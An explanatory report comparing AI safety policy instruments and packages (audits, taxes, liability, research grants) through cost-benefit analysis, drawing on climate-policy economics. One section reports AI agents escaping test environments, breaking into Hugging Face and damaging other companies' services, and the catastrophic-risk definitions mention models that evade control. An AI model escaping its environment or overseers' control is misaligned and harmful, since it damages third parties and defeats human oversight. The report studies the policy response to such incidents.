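# Policy packages and single instruments for AI safety, compared by cost-benefit analysis in advance

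## The instruments and the method of comparison

Governments have three broad ways to make artificial intelligence safer. They can regulate the companies that develop it, put a price on the risks those companies create, or pay for research that makes the technology less dangerous. A single tool, such as a testing rule, a tax or a research grant, is called a policy instrument, and two or more instruments used against the same problem form a package. Economists compare instruments and packages with cost-benefit analysis, which adds up each policy's expected costs and benefits in money. An analysis done before a government adopts the policy is called an ex-ante appraisal.

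American state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), the source of this count, sorts the harms behind the bills into six categories, from disinformation to security threats. The laws most relevant to this report address a narrow band of harm from "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems. California, New York and Illinois all define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

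### Three families of instrument

Regulation consists of rules about what developers must or may not do, including compulsory tests, approvals before release, audits and limits on computing power. A new example is Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act of July 2026, the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the act, every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Heavier duties, including the audit, apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. From January 2028, each of these large developers must hire an auditor every year and give it unredacted documents, and neither may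 have a financial interest in the other. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

Pricing, through taxes, liability for damage or compulsory insurance, makes the dangerous choice more expensive but leaves the decision to the developer. The closest existing example is commercial AI insurance, which some firms already sell and buy voluntarily. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) explains the mechanism with an example from commercial property, where insurers raised premiums in disaster-prone areas and owners put on new roofs to negotiate better rates. It also lists reasons why AI is harder to insure than a building. Insurers cannot easily inspect how a model works, and because many businesses rely on the same few models, one fault can set off claims across several industries at once.

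Tomei and colleagues also classify auditing as a market mechanism, which is correct when a company buys an audit to reassure its customers. But an audit that the law requires is a form of regulation, even when a private firm performs it and the developer pays.

Research funding covers grants, subsidies and public laboratories. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, both tests frontier models with its own staff and gives grants to outside researchers through its Alignment Project. Such funding adds to the available safety methods but gives companies no reason to use them.

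### Four failures

The case for any of these instruments depends on a reason why developers, left alone, would do too little about safety. Economists would recognise four market failures of this kind in AI.

Harm to outsiders, or an externality, is the most familiar. In July 2026 some 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in November that agents had escaped their test environments, entered other companies' services and caused damage there, as reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A developer's own investment arithmetic can leave such damage out. Tomei and colleagues write the value of a risky AI project to a company as

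RAV = E(X) − λ·σ(X)

where E(X) is the expected private return, σ(X) the spread of possible returns and λ the company's dislike of risk. Suppose a project has an expected return of $30 million and a spread of $20 million, and λ is 0.5. The company values it at $20 million and goes ahead. Now add a 1% chance of $4 billion in damage to strangers. The expected harm is $40 million, more than the whole expected return, yet nothing in the formula has changed. A tax of $40 million would bring the harm into E(X) and stop the project.

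Safety knowledge that others can copy creates the opposite problem. A company that finds a reliable way to catch a model deceiving its operators pays the full cost of the research, while its rivals can read the paper and use the method for free. Economists call this benefit to others a knowledge spillover. Because the company cannot charge for it, it does less of this research than would be worthwhile for society. A tax on harm only partly corrects this, because a company's tax bill falls when its own models become safer but not when its research makes a competitor's models safer.

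Developers would still race to release even if they bore every harm themselves. In an invented example, two companies can each spend three months testing before a release. If both test, each gains 8. If neither does, each gains 6, because accidents reduce profits. If only one tests, the company that skips testing takes the market and gains 10, while its rival gains 3. Each company gains more by skipping whatever the other does (10 rather than 8, or 6 rather than 3), so both skip and each gains 6 instead of 8. This is the usual argument for a rule that binds all developers at once.

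The last failure is that developers know more about the risks than regulators do. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* gives this as the main reason for independent audits, noting that companies hold technical knowledge that outsiders may lack and that detailed technical rules could quickly go out of date. Virkkunen said that the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces European rules on general-purpose models, receives incident reports but has no overall picture and has learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A duty to disclose is not enough in those cases, because the developer has to discover the problem first.

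No family of instruments deals with all four failures. Pricing suits harm to outsiders, provided somebody can measure the harm. Research funding suits spillovers, binding rules suit racing, and audits and reporting duties suit hidden information. The argument that each failure needs its own instrument starts from this match, although one instrument can sometimes do part of what another does.

### The steps of a cost-benefit analysis

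An analyst starts with the **baseline**, meaning what would happen without the policy, including existing laws and company practice. This step can decide the result. Illinois copied most of its act from California and New York, and Latham & Watkins advise that companies already complying with those states' laws will need only modest adjustments, apart from the audit. An appraisal of the Illinois act is therefore largely an appraisal of the audit. Some outside auditing may happen without the act, because six companies promised the White House in September 2026 that they would work with outside auditors or evaluators. If they keep the promise, the analyst can credit the act only with penalties, published findings, and audits of firms that did not sign.

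The analyst next lists the **options**, which should include doing nothing, each instrument alone and the combinations. An analyst who compares a package only with doing nothing may well find that its benefits exceed its costs, but miss that one instrument in it delivers most of the benefit at a fraction of the cost.

**Costs** are the resources that people give up. For an audit rule, they include the time of auditors, engineers and agency staff, and any delay to useful products. These costs depend on legal details such as the audit's scope. Latham & Watkins describe an audit of compliance with the act's requirements generally, while DLA Piper (2026) quotes wording that confines it to the section on companies' safety frameworks. The narrower audit would cost less but find fewer violations. Latham & Watkins also expect few firms to have both audit experience and expertise in frontier models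 at first, which would raise fees.

A tax needs different treatment because the payment itself is a transfer. If a developer pays $50 million in tax, the treasury has $50 million more to spend, and society as a whole has lost nothing. But suppose the tax also leads the developer to cancel a product that would have been worth $8 million more to its makers and users than it cost to build. That $8 million is a real cost, and the analyst weighs it against the harm the product would have done. The staff time spent collecting the tax is also a cost. An auditor's fee looks similar in the developer's accounts, but most of it buys the working hours of skilled people who could have been doing something else. A company may therefore prefer a $5 million audit to a $50 million tax even when the tax costs society less.

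**Benefits** are mostly harms avoided, and the largest of these are deaths. Analysts convert avoided deaths into money with the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their own risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. The value of a statistical life in that group is therefore $10 million, which reflects what its members would pay to reduce small risks rather than the worth of any particular person's life.

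The method is reliable only for small risks. A value of $10 million per life is usable for a disaster that kills fifty people, but applying it to extinction extrapolates far beyond the data. Multiplied by eight billion people, it comes to $80 quadrillion, several hundred times what the world produces in a year. Nobody could pay that sum, and studies of wages in dangerous jobs provide no evidence of what people would give up to prevent everyone's death.

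**Discounting** makes costs and benefits from different years comparable. A benefit B that arrives in t years has a present value of B/(1 + r)ᵗ, where r is the yearly discount rate. At 3%, avoiding $1 billion of damage ten years from now is worth $744 million today, and at 7% it is worth $508 million. Since safety measures tend to cost money early and produce benefits later, a high rate lowers their estimated net benefit.

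**Net benefit** is discounted benefits minus discounted costs. In an invented example, an incident near the statutory threshold would kill 50 people and destroy $1 billion of property. At $10 million per statistical life, the loss is $1.5 billion. If audits cut the yearly chance of such an incident from 4% to 2%, they are worth $30 million a year. If they cost $20 million a year, the net benefit is $10 million a year, or about $46 million over five years at a 3% discount rate. But no one has measured how much audits reduce the chance of an incident, and if they cut it only to 3%, the yearly benefit falls to $15 million and the rule loses about $23 million over the five years.

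### Known odds and deep uncertainty

Some policies have uncertain outcomes with known odds. Tomei and colleagues use a lottery to illustrate expected value and spread. If a lottery sells a million tickets and pays one prize of $1 million, each ticket has expected winnings of $1. The buyer does not know who will win, but the calculation is indisputable.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, notes that experts disagree on how likely severe harms from frontier AI are. They also disagree about how to define artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people on nearly all cognitive tasks, whether and when anyone can build it, and how long it would take to spread. Economists speak of deep uncertainty when analysts cannot agree on the probabilities, the model or even the list of outcomes, and all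 three are in dispute for frontier AI.

Past incidents are little help in estimating the chance of a rare disaster with stronger models, because the record is short and covers only weaker ones. As of early November 2026, the leading laboratories had disclosed no incident that caused more than $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

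GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an evidence dilemma in which acting before there is good evidence may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed. California's SB 53 requires companies to disclose how they manage risk, partly so that later policies can rest on better evidence. A cost-benefit analysis of the law should therefore include this information as a benefit, though it is harder to measure than avoided damage.

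### What is in force in late 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine them a year later (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them, and that fines run up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. But the evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission's visible steps so far have been requests for information, beginning on 24 August, and on 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents.

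In the United States, the main addition since October is a Commerce Department interim rule of 16 November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) explain in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it addresses a loophole through which Chinese developers rented computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres. The rule limits computing power, but its purpose is export control more than safety.

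| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Family | Pricing or research funding alongside it | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force, with powers to evaluate, restrict and fine | Regulation | Neither; fines apply to breaches | Legal 500; Stan |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Regulation | No price on risk; the act also provides for planning a public computing cluster for research | Latham & Watkins on the duties |
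| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Regulation | Neither | Latham & Watkins |
| Illinois audit law | Signed; disclosure from January 2027, audits from January 2028 | Regulation | Neither; fees cover administration | Latham & Watkins |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026; voluntary, without penalties or a supervising agency | Regulation in form (controls and audits), not binding | Neither | National Law Review |
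| US rule on renting restricted chips | Interim rule issued November 2026 | Regulation | Neither | Lau and colleagues |

Companies pay the fines in these laws for breaking a rule, so a compliant company whose model does great damage owes nothing under them. A tax set to match the harm would instead put a price on the risk. The fines in Illinois are also small. The maximum for a repeat violation is $3 million, or 0.3% of the $1 billion in damage that marks a catastrophe under the act. The act gives victims no right to sue. For most governments, then, the baseline is already some regulation, and the question is what a price or a research budget would add to it.

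Several proposals appeared in the autumn. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that California published recommendations on 18 November that included emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories. Representative Lori Trahan released a new version of her federal FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic sent members of Congress a draft bill that would let the government ask a judge to halt a model that posed a near-term catastrophic risk. These three proposals all use regulation. Lau and colleagues describe a roadmap from the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, that also uses pricing, combining liability rules with compulsory incident reports and government power to halt deployment.

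## When several instruments beat one

In 1952, the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen published the oldest rule for deciding when a second instrument is worth adding. A government needs one instrument for each target, as *Instrument Mixes for Environmental Policy* (Braathen, 2007) summarises the rule.

### Two targets and two instruments

Suppose a government wants to cut the expected yearly harm from AI by $120 million and also wants companies and universities to produce $60 million of safety research that everyone can use. It can tax risky releases at a rate of T per cent and spend G million dollars on research grants. In this invented example the effects are

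H = 20T + G

R = 5T + G

where H is the cut in harm and R the amount of shared research, both in millions of dollars. A tax of 6% meets the first target but produces only $30 million of research. A tax of 12% meets the research target but cuts harm by $240 million, twice what the government wanted, and companies cancel useful products along the way. Grants alone fail too, because $60 million of grants cuts harm by only $60 million. Together, a 4% tax and $40 million of grants meet both targets exactly.

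One instrument can hit two targets only by luck, when the targets happen to stand in the same ratio as its effects. A second instrument helps only if it works differently from the first. With two instruments x₁ and x₂ and two targets y₁ and y₂, the general system is

y₁ = a₁₁x₁ + a₁₂x₂

y₂ = a₂₁x₁ + a₂₂x₂

and it has a solution for every pair of targets only if a₁₁a₂₂ − a₁₂a₂₁ is not zero. In the example this number is 20 × 1 − 1 × 5 = 15. If the government replaced the grants with a second tax that had effects of 40 and 10, the number would be 20 × 10 − 40 × 5 = 0. The two taxes would move harm and research in the same proportion, and the government would in effect still have one instrument.

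Braathen extends the rule by adding an instrument for every further market failure that bears on the problem, but he doubts that anyone can do the counting. In his case studies of water pollution, household waste and energy efficiency, both the targets and the instruments are hard to count. Instruments in AI laws are hard to count too. Illinois requires public reports, incident reports and a yearly audit, which could be three instruments or one. *Designing an Effective Climate-Policy Mix* (van den Bergh, Castro and colleagues, 2021) points out that even a market in pollution permits is arguably a mix, because the government fixes the total and trading sets a price. Tinbergen's rule therefore explains why a single instrument may fall short, but it cannot give the right number of instruments for a package.

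### Second-best reasons for a package

A single instrument is enough to control pollution efficiently if markets work perfectly in every other respect and policies cost nothing to run. *Using a Policy Mix for Pollution Control* (Lehmann 2008) traces this view to economists such as Arthur Pigou and John Dales, who made those assumptions when they argued for a single tax or a single permit market. When the assumptions fail, economists look for the second-best policy, which is the best one available while some failure or constraint remains.

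Bennear and Stavins (2007), in *Second-best theory and the use of multiple policy instruments*, identify two situations in which the second-best policy may contain several instruments. In the first, a market has several failures and policymakers can correct only some of them at a time. In the second, policymakers face a constraint, often political, that they cannot remove.

The standard example of several market failures at once is pollution combined with knowledge spillovers. A pollution tax alone only partly corrects this combination. Lehmann reports an argument against raising the tax to make up for the missing research. A higher tax encourages every way of cutting emissions equally, but some investments lead to far more innovation than others, and a research subsidy can target those directly. The best level of each instrument also depends on the other. In one model Lehmann reviews, with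 two competing companies, the best policy was a research subsidy plus a tax set below the damage from pollution, so an analyst who set the tax as though it were the only policy would have set it too high.

Hidden information can also weaken a tax. For example, a tenant pays the heating bill while the landlord decides on insulation. A fuel tax should make well-insulated flats more attractive to tenants, but they cannot see how well a flat holds heat, so landlords cannot recover the cost of insulating it. Lehmann concludes that the tax works better when landlords must also show tenants an energy certificate.

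A package can also beat a single instrument when politics keeps that instrument too weak. Suppose each unit of pollution does $50 of damage but the legislature will not pass a tax above $20. A measure that prevents one unit for $35 would bring society a net benefit of $15, but a $20 tax will not lead any company to adopt it. A rule requiring the measure would secure that benefit. If the legislature later raised the tax to $50, companies would adopt the measure anyway and the rule would add only paperwork. The case for the package therefore holds only while the legislature keeps the tax too low.

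Several failures do not always call for several public instruments. Companies can sometimes deal with spillovers by doing research jointly, and Lehmann cites a model in which the best policy was to use only a pollution control and allow such joint ventures. Levinson (2010) argues in *Belts and Suspenders* that a sensible research subsidy would ordinarily cover the whole economy, not only technologies that reduce emissions, because research spills over in every industry. He accepts, though, that there may be further reasons for targeting it.

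Lehmann also gives a reason for a package that needs only one market failure. The ideal single instrument may be too expensive to run. He compares policies by

D = N − K

where N is the net value of reducing the harm and K is the transaction cost, meaning the cost of designing, monitoring and enforcing the policy. A package is justified when its D is positive and larger than the D of any single instrument or private arrangement. His example is a pollutant that does more damage in some places than in others. In theory, a company should hold a separate permit for every place its smoke reaches. In practice, the cost of managing so many permits has kept governments from adopting the scheme.

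An ideal tax on AI would have a similar problem, because the government would need to estimate the expected harm of every release. Suppose such a tax had an N of $100 million a year and a K of $120 million, and so lost $20 million. A flat tax on computing power might have an N of $50 million and a K of $10 million. Adding compulsory tests for the riskiest models might raise N to $85 million and K to $25 million. The package would then be worth $60 million, against $40 million for the flat tax alone. These figures are invented, and an analyst would have to estimate N and K for each option.

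Bennear and Stavins warn that their argument does not justify every mix that governments use. Braathen doubts that such arguments were always the main reason for the mixes he studied. The theory describes conditions under which a package can be best, but an appraisal still has to show that a particular package meets them.

### Prices, limits and a mixture of both

A tax fixes the price of causing harm and lets companies decide how much harm to prevent, while a rule or a cap fixes the amount and leaves the cost uncertain. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) works out which is better when the government has to choose before it knows the costs. With full knowledge, the two work equally well, because the government can find the quantity at which one more unit of safety costs what it is worth, then either order that quantity or set a price that leads companies to choose it.

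Under uncertainty the comparison depends on

Δ = σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″)

Here Δ is the expected net benefit of the best price minus that of the best quantity limit. The variance σ² measures how far marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, may be from the government's estimate. C″ is the slope of marginal cost, which is positive because each further unit costs more than the last. B″ is the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative because each further unit is worth less. The formula treats both slopes as constant near the best quantity. Since σ² and C″ are positive, Δ has the same sign as C″ + B″. A price is therefore better when marginal cost rises more steeply than marginal benefit falls, and a limit is better when marginal cost rises less steeply.

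In an invented example, a government expects ten weeks of testing to be best, because another week would then cost $10 million and bring $10 million of benefit. Each further week costs $2 million more than the one before. The cost of every week may turn out to be $4 million higher or lower than expected, with equal odds, so σ² is 16. A rule requires ten weeks whatever the cost. A tax that falls by $10 million for every week of testing leads the company to test for eight weeks if testing is expensive and twelve if it is cheap. If the benefit of each further week falls by only $0.5 million, this flexibility is useful and Δ is +$3 million. If it falls by $4 million, stopping at eight weeks gives up too much safety and Δ is −$4 million.

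Uncertainty about benefits does not appear in the formula because it makes both instruments perform worse by the same amount, but this holds only if costs and benefits vary independently. If safety tends to be most expensive when it is most valuable, a price leads companies to cut back on it at those times, which favors the limit. In Weitzman's extension to many companies, a single price leads those with low costs to do more and those with high costs to do less, which favors prices more as the number of companies grows and their costs differ more.

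His clearest case for a limit is a benefit that changes suddenly at some threshold. For example, a rescue operation may need a certain number of flights. Setting a price for flights would be efficient in the narrow sense, but too few planes might turn up, so ordering the required number would be safer. *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty* (Hill, 2024) drops the assumption that regulators can assign probabilities to costs. It compares policies by their worst expected result over a range of possible probabilities. Permits did better than taxes when regulators were severely uncertain about how steeply the cost of cutting emissions rises.

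Governments can combine a price with a quantity limit. Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, proposed a scheme that does this with charges and tradable licences. One way to run such a scheme is to issue a fixed number of permits, sell more at a ceiling price and buy permits back at a floor price. If the government sets the floor at zero and the ceiling too high to be reached, it has an ordinary permit market. If it sets both at the same price, it has a tax. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, credits Roberts and Spence with the conclusion that the best combination cannot do worse than a pure price or a pure limit, because both are special cases of the combination.

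In the testing example, suppose each further week is worth $2 million less than the last, so that Δ is zero and the tax and the rule are equally good. If the government keeps ten weeks as the standard but charges $12 million for each week skipped and pays $8 million for each extra week, the company tests for nine weeks if testing is expensive and eleven if it is cheap, which is the best amount in each case. The mixture is worth $2 million more than either instrument alone. Although there is only one market failure to correct, the second instrument helps because it makes up for the government's ignorance of costs.

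Trading between companies adds a further gain. *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control under Asymmetric Information* (Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington, 2010) explains that trade makes the last unit of pollution control cost the same for every company, even when the regulator does not know the costs. The paper also notes that trade makes the scheme harder to administer, and that simple formulas for its best settings exist only under very special conditions. A mixture is guaranteed to do at least as well as a simple tax only with the best possible settings and before counting the cost of running the scheme, so a badly designed mixture can still do worse.

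### The interaction effect

To find out whether two instruments help or hinder each other, an analyst needs four estimates. If V is the net benefit of a policy, the interaction effect of instruments A and B is

I = V(A and B) − V(A) − V(B) + V(neither)

When the analyst measures everything against the baseline, V(neither) is zero. Suppose an audit rule alone is worth $40 million, a tax alone $25 million and the two together $55 million. The interaction effect is $55 million − $40 million − $25 million = −$10 million, because the instruments prevent some of the same harm. The package is still worth $15 million more than the audit rule alone.

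A positive interaction is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a package to beat a single instrument. The gain from adding B to A is V(B) − V(neither) + I. If the tax alone would lose $20 million and the interaction effect were +$10 million, adding the tax would still lose $10 million.

Climate researchers often use a narrower measure. Van den Bergh and colleagues classify packages by how much they cut emissions, leaving out costs. Synergy is zero when the instruments' effects simply add up, positive when one instrument strengthens the other, and negative when one weakens the other. In the worst case, which they call backfire, the package cuts emissions by less than its best instrument would alone. A package that cuts emissions exactly as much as its best instrument doesn't count as backfire, but its net benefit is lower than that instrument's because the second instrument also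 costs money.

The sign of the interaction can also determine which instruments to combine. *Prices vs Quantities with Multiple Pollutants* (2013) examines a regulator who controls two pollutants without knowing companies' costs. If efforts to cut the two pollutants are complements, the best policy is sometimes a tax on one and a quota on the other, even when both pollutants have the same costs and benefits. If the efforts are substitutes, using the same instrument for both pollutants works better than mixing the two.

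### How packages fail

The best-studied failure is adding a rule to a binding cap. Suppose two industries must together cut emissions by 20 units, and in each industry the marginal cost starts at zero and rises by $1 with every unit. Under a permit market, each cuts 10 units, the permit price is $10 and the total cost is $100. If a rule then forces one industry to cut 14 units, the other needs to cut only 6, and the permit price falls to $6. Total emissions stay the same, but the total cost rises to $116. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing emissions down in one place makes them rise in another.

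Levinson gives a simple test for rules added to a permit market. If a company can meet the rule for less than the permit price, it would have done so anyway, and the rule adds only some administration. If meeting the rule costs more than the permit price, the rule raises costs without reducing total emissions. Analysts may find it hard to predict which case applies. Levinson cites a comparison of forecasts with results for American regulations, in which 14 forecasts of total cost were too high and 3 were too low. The largest overestimates were for taxes and permit markets. The permit price may therefore be lower than expected, and a rule that seemed harmless in the appraisal may become expensive.

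Under a tax, by contrast, an added rule can reduce total emissions. With a tax of $10 in the same example, each industry would cut 10 units. A rule that forced one of them to cut 14 would reduce the total by a further 4 units, because the tax rate would stay the same and the other industry would still cut 10. The extra cuts would cost $48, which is worthwhile if those 4 units would have done more damage than that. A government that wants to keep a cap can avoid much of the problem by issuing fewer permits when their price drops. Burtraw, Holt and colleagues (2020), in *Quantities with Prices*, find that cuts from companion policies then add to those from the cap.

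Packages can also charge twice for the same harm. Suppose an AI product would earn its developer $60 million and cause $40 million of expected harm to outsiders, for a net gain to society of $20 million. If a tax and a liability rule each charge the full $40 million, the developer expects to pay $80 million and cancels the product. Because either instrument would be correct alone, an analyst has to estimate the effects of the package as a whole to catch the mistake.

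Each additional instrument needs staff, monitoring and enforcement. Van den Bergh and colleagues add that complicated packages make it harder to compare how strict different countries' policies are, which makes international agreement more difficult. If one agency runs both instruments with the same staff, the second may also weaken the first, and that loss is part of the interaction effect.

Some instruments survive for reasons that have little to do with efficiency. Keohane, Revesz and Stavins, in *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy*, describe thirty years in which American policy departed strikingly from economists' advice, including their preference for market-based instruments. Mixes can arise from compromises between groups that want different policies, or because new laws leave old ones in place. Levinson describes climate permits as added to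 decades of traditional standards. Politics can still justify a mix in Bennear and Stavins's sense, but only if it blocks a better policy, which is not the case when an old rule remains only because nobody has tried to repeal it.

### Which conditions AI meets

AI plausibly has several market failures that make each other worse. Spillovers leave the industry with too few safety methods, which makes every later attempt to prevent harm more expensive. Levinson's objection to targeted research subsidies is also weaker here, since a general subsidy for AI research would fund more capable models as well as safer ones. Customers who cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one are in much the same position as the tenants, which supports combining a price with disclosure or audits. But Lehmann's conditions also require that correcting each failure be worth its cost, and nobody has measured this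 for AI.

The argument from transaction costs applies more clearly. Setting a tax equal to expected harm requires an estimate that experts cannot agree on, while checking whether a developer ran a required test is easier. Weitzman makes the same point about open-pit mines, where it is nearly impossible to measure the pollution that seeps into the ground but easy to check for the right equipment. A reporting rule can also provide the information needed to set a tax or write insurance. Braathen considers this kind of support between instruments a good reason to combine them.

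Weitzman's slope test points towards limits rather than prices for catastrophic risks, though the evidence is weak. For carbon dioxide, economists using his framework strongly favour taxes, because the damage comes from the total stock in the atmosphere and a few years' emissions barely change it. A single AI release, by contrast, could do great damage at once, and a safeguard that is slightly too weak may give almost no protection. Frontier developers are also few and use similar technology, so a price would gain little by shifting effort between them. The most capable models may be the most dangerous and the hardest to test, which would strengthen the case for limits. For frequent, smaller harms, the marginal benefit is probably flatter, so a price looks more attractive. One package consistent with the theory would therefore combine minimum rules against catastrophe with a price on ordinary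 damage.

Different governments might also choose different instruments. *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) shows that the same slope test holds for each of several jurisdictions that affect one another, if their uncertainties are independent. This condition is doubtful for AI, because companies sell the same models in many countries and a surprise about one model affects all those countries.

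Tradable permits fit AI poorly. Trading works for carbon dioxide because a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from. But a week of testing at one laboratory does not make up for a week skipped at another that is about to release a dangerous model. Permits for computing power would be easier to count, but the same amount of computing could be far riskier when a careless developer uses it.

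The waterbed effect would become a danger if a government capped total computing power and also restricted particular uses, because companies could move the freed capacity to other uses. None of the main AI laws in force sets a total cap with tradable permits. Administration is a more immediate problem, because estimating the harm for a risk tax would take people with many of the same skills as the staff of the European Commission's small evaluation unit.

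## What climate models found when they scored packages

Economists have already compared packages with single instruments for climate policy, where they can count emissions in tons and use market data to estimate the cost of cutting them. Their results show how much a second instrument can save or waste.

### Six ways to make the same cut

Fischer and Newell (2008), in *Environmental and technology policies for climate mitigation*, modeled the American electricity sector. In their model, coal, gas and renewable plants compete while nuclear and hydroelectric output stays fixed. During the first five years, renewable companies can lower their future costs through research and production experience ("learning by doing"). They use the cheaper technology over the next twenty years. Companies capture only half the value of what they learn, and the rest goes to others.

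In Fischer and Newell's model, a price of $7 per ton of carbon dioxide cut total emissions by 4.8%. They then worked out how strong each of five other policies would have to be to achieve the same cut. Because the climate benefit is the same in every case, the policies differ only in cost.

| Policy | Strength needed for a 4.8% cut | Cost per year | Cost relative to the emissions price |
|---|---|---|---|
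| Price on emissions | $7 per ton | $0.24 billion | 1.00 |
| Tradable standard for average emissions per unit of electricity | 765 tons per gigawatt-hour, later 743 | $0.33 billion | 1.41 |
| Tax on electricity from fossil fuels | 0.83 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.38 billion | 1.61 |
| Required share of renewables | 6.0%, later 9.6% | $0.48 billion | 2.04 |
| Subsidy for renewable electricity | 1.4 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.58 billion | 2.47 |
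| Subsidy for renewable research | 88% of research costs | $2.9 billion | 12.49 |

The emissions price is cheapest because it encourages every way of cutting emissions. Power companies switch from coal to gas, customers use less electricity because it costs more, and renewable output grows. Each of the other policies weakens or leaves out at least one of these responses.

The research subsidy leaves out most ways of cutting emissions. Emissions fall by only 0.4% in the first five years, before the new technology is ready, so nearly all of the cut has to come later. Even then, cheap renewables mainly replace gas, whose output falls by 18.8%. Coal emits more than twice as much per unit of electricity, but its output falls by only 4.3%. Electricity also becomes 3% cheaper, so customers use slightly more of it. To compensate, research has to lower the cost of renewables by an extra 25%, compared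 with 4% under the emissions price, and companies have to do about 41 times as much research as they would without any policy.

An 88% research subsidy pays for some projects that are not worth doing. Suppose a project produces knowledge worth $100, of which the company keeps $50. If the project costs $80, the company will not start it alone but will if the government pays half. If it costs $120, it should not go ahead, and with a 50% subsidy it does not, because the company would pay $60 to gain $50. With an 88% subsidy, the company pays only $14.40, so it goes ahead and society loses $20. The best research subsidy in the model is therefore 1 − ρ, where ρ is the share of the value that companies keep. Since ρ is 0.5, the best subsidy is 50%.

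The best package combines a 50% research subsidy with a $4.50 emissions price and a subsidy of 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour for learning by doing. It uses one instrument for each of three market failures, as Tinbergen's rule suggests. Before counting the climate benefit, the package leaves society $0.04 billion a year better off, while an emissions price alone costs $0.24 billion a year for the same 4.8% cut in emissions. Most of the difference comes from the research subsidy. By itself, that subsidy would gain society $0.20 billion a year but cut emissions by only 1.4%. Research support is therefore valuable alongside an emissions price, but using it instead of the price would be very expensive.

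Fischer and Newell repeated the comparison under eleven other sets of assumptions. The research subsidy always cost the most, between 3.5 and 44 times as much as the emissions price, even when companies kept only a quarter of the value of their research. No single policy cost less than the emissions price, although the standard matched it when customers did not respond to electricity prices. But the model covers only moderate emissions cuts and gradual improvements to existing technology. Fischer and Newell think research subsidies would probably matter more for deep cuts that depend on a breakthrough.

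### The cost of delay

In Fischer and Newell's model, only renewable technology responds to research. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues let researchers improve either clean or dirty technology. Without a policy, innovation goes to the dirty sector, so the gap between the two technologies widens.

The best policy in their model combines a carbon tax with a subsidy for clean research. A tax alone could redirect research by making dirty products less profitable. But it would have to be high enough to make researchers abandon dirty technology, which is more advanced, and meanwhile everyone would pay it on the dirty products they still needed. In his lecture slides *Climate Change and Technology*, Acemoglu says a tax alone would reduce short-run consumption too much. With a subsidy to redirect research, the tax can be lower.

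Both instruments can be temporary if clean products are good enough substitutes for dirty ones, because companies keep improving clean technology without help once it is ahead. In an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu and colleagues divide the world into North and South and find that, if the substitutes are close enough, regulation in the North alone may be enough to avoid a global disaster.

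Delay lengthens the later period of slow growth, because clean technology has further to catch up. As a simplified example, suppose clean technology is half as productive as dirty technology, and only the one researchers work on improves, by 2% a year. If a government redirects them to clean technology today, clean technology catches up in 35 years. If the government waits ten years, dirty technology improves by another 22% and catching up takes 45 years from that later start, so the ten-year delay postpones the end of the transition by twenty years.

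These results depend on the assumption that research builds on whichever technology is already ahead. The research subsidy also changes which technologies will exist when later governments choose their policies. This is a reason to use a package, and a comparison of yearly costs leaves it out.

### Good and bad additions to a carbon price

Governments often add many other policies to a carbon price as well as a research subsidy. Fischer, Newell and Preonas (2014) extended the 2008 model to test such additions in *Environmental and Technology Policy Options in the Electricity Sector*. They separated solar power from more mature renewables such as wind, and allowed for buyers who undervalue energy efficiency, such as tenants who cannot see how well a flat is insulated. They also set a much tougher target, a 40% cut in emissions over the whole period to 2040.

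An emissions price that rises from about $14 to $35 a ton meets this target at a cost of $10.1 billion a year. Adding the best research and learning subsidies lowers the cost to $8.5 billion, a saving of 16%. If buyers undervalue energy savings by 10%, the best package also includes a 10% subsidy for efficiency and costs 25% less than the emissions price alone. In the 2008 model, the package saved more than the emissions price alone cost. One likely reason for the difference is that correcting research spillovers brings a limited gain, while the cost of cutting emissions grows quickly as the target becomes stricter.

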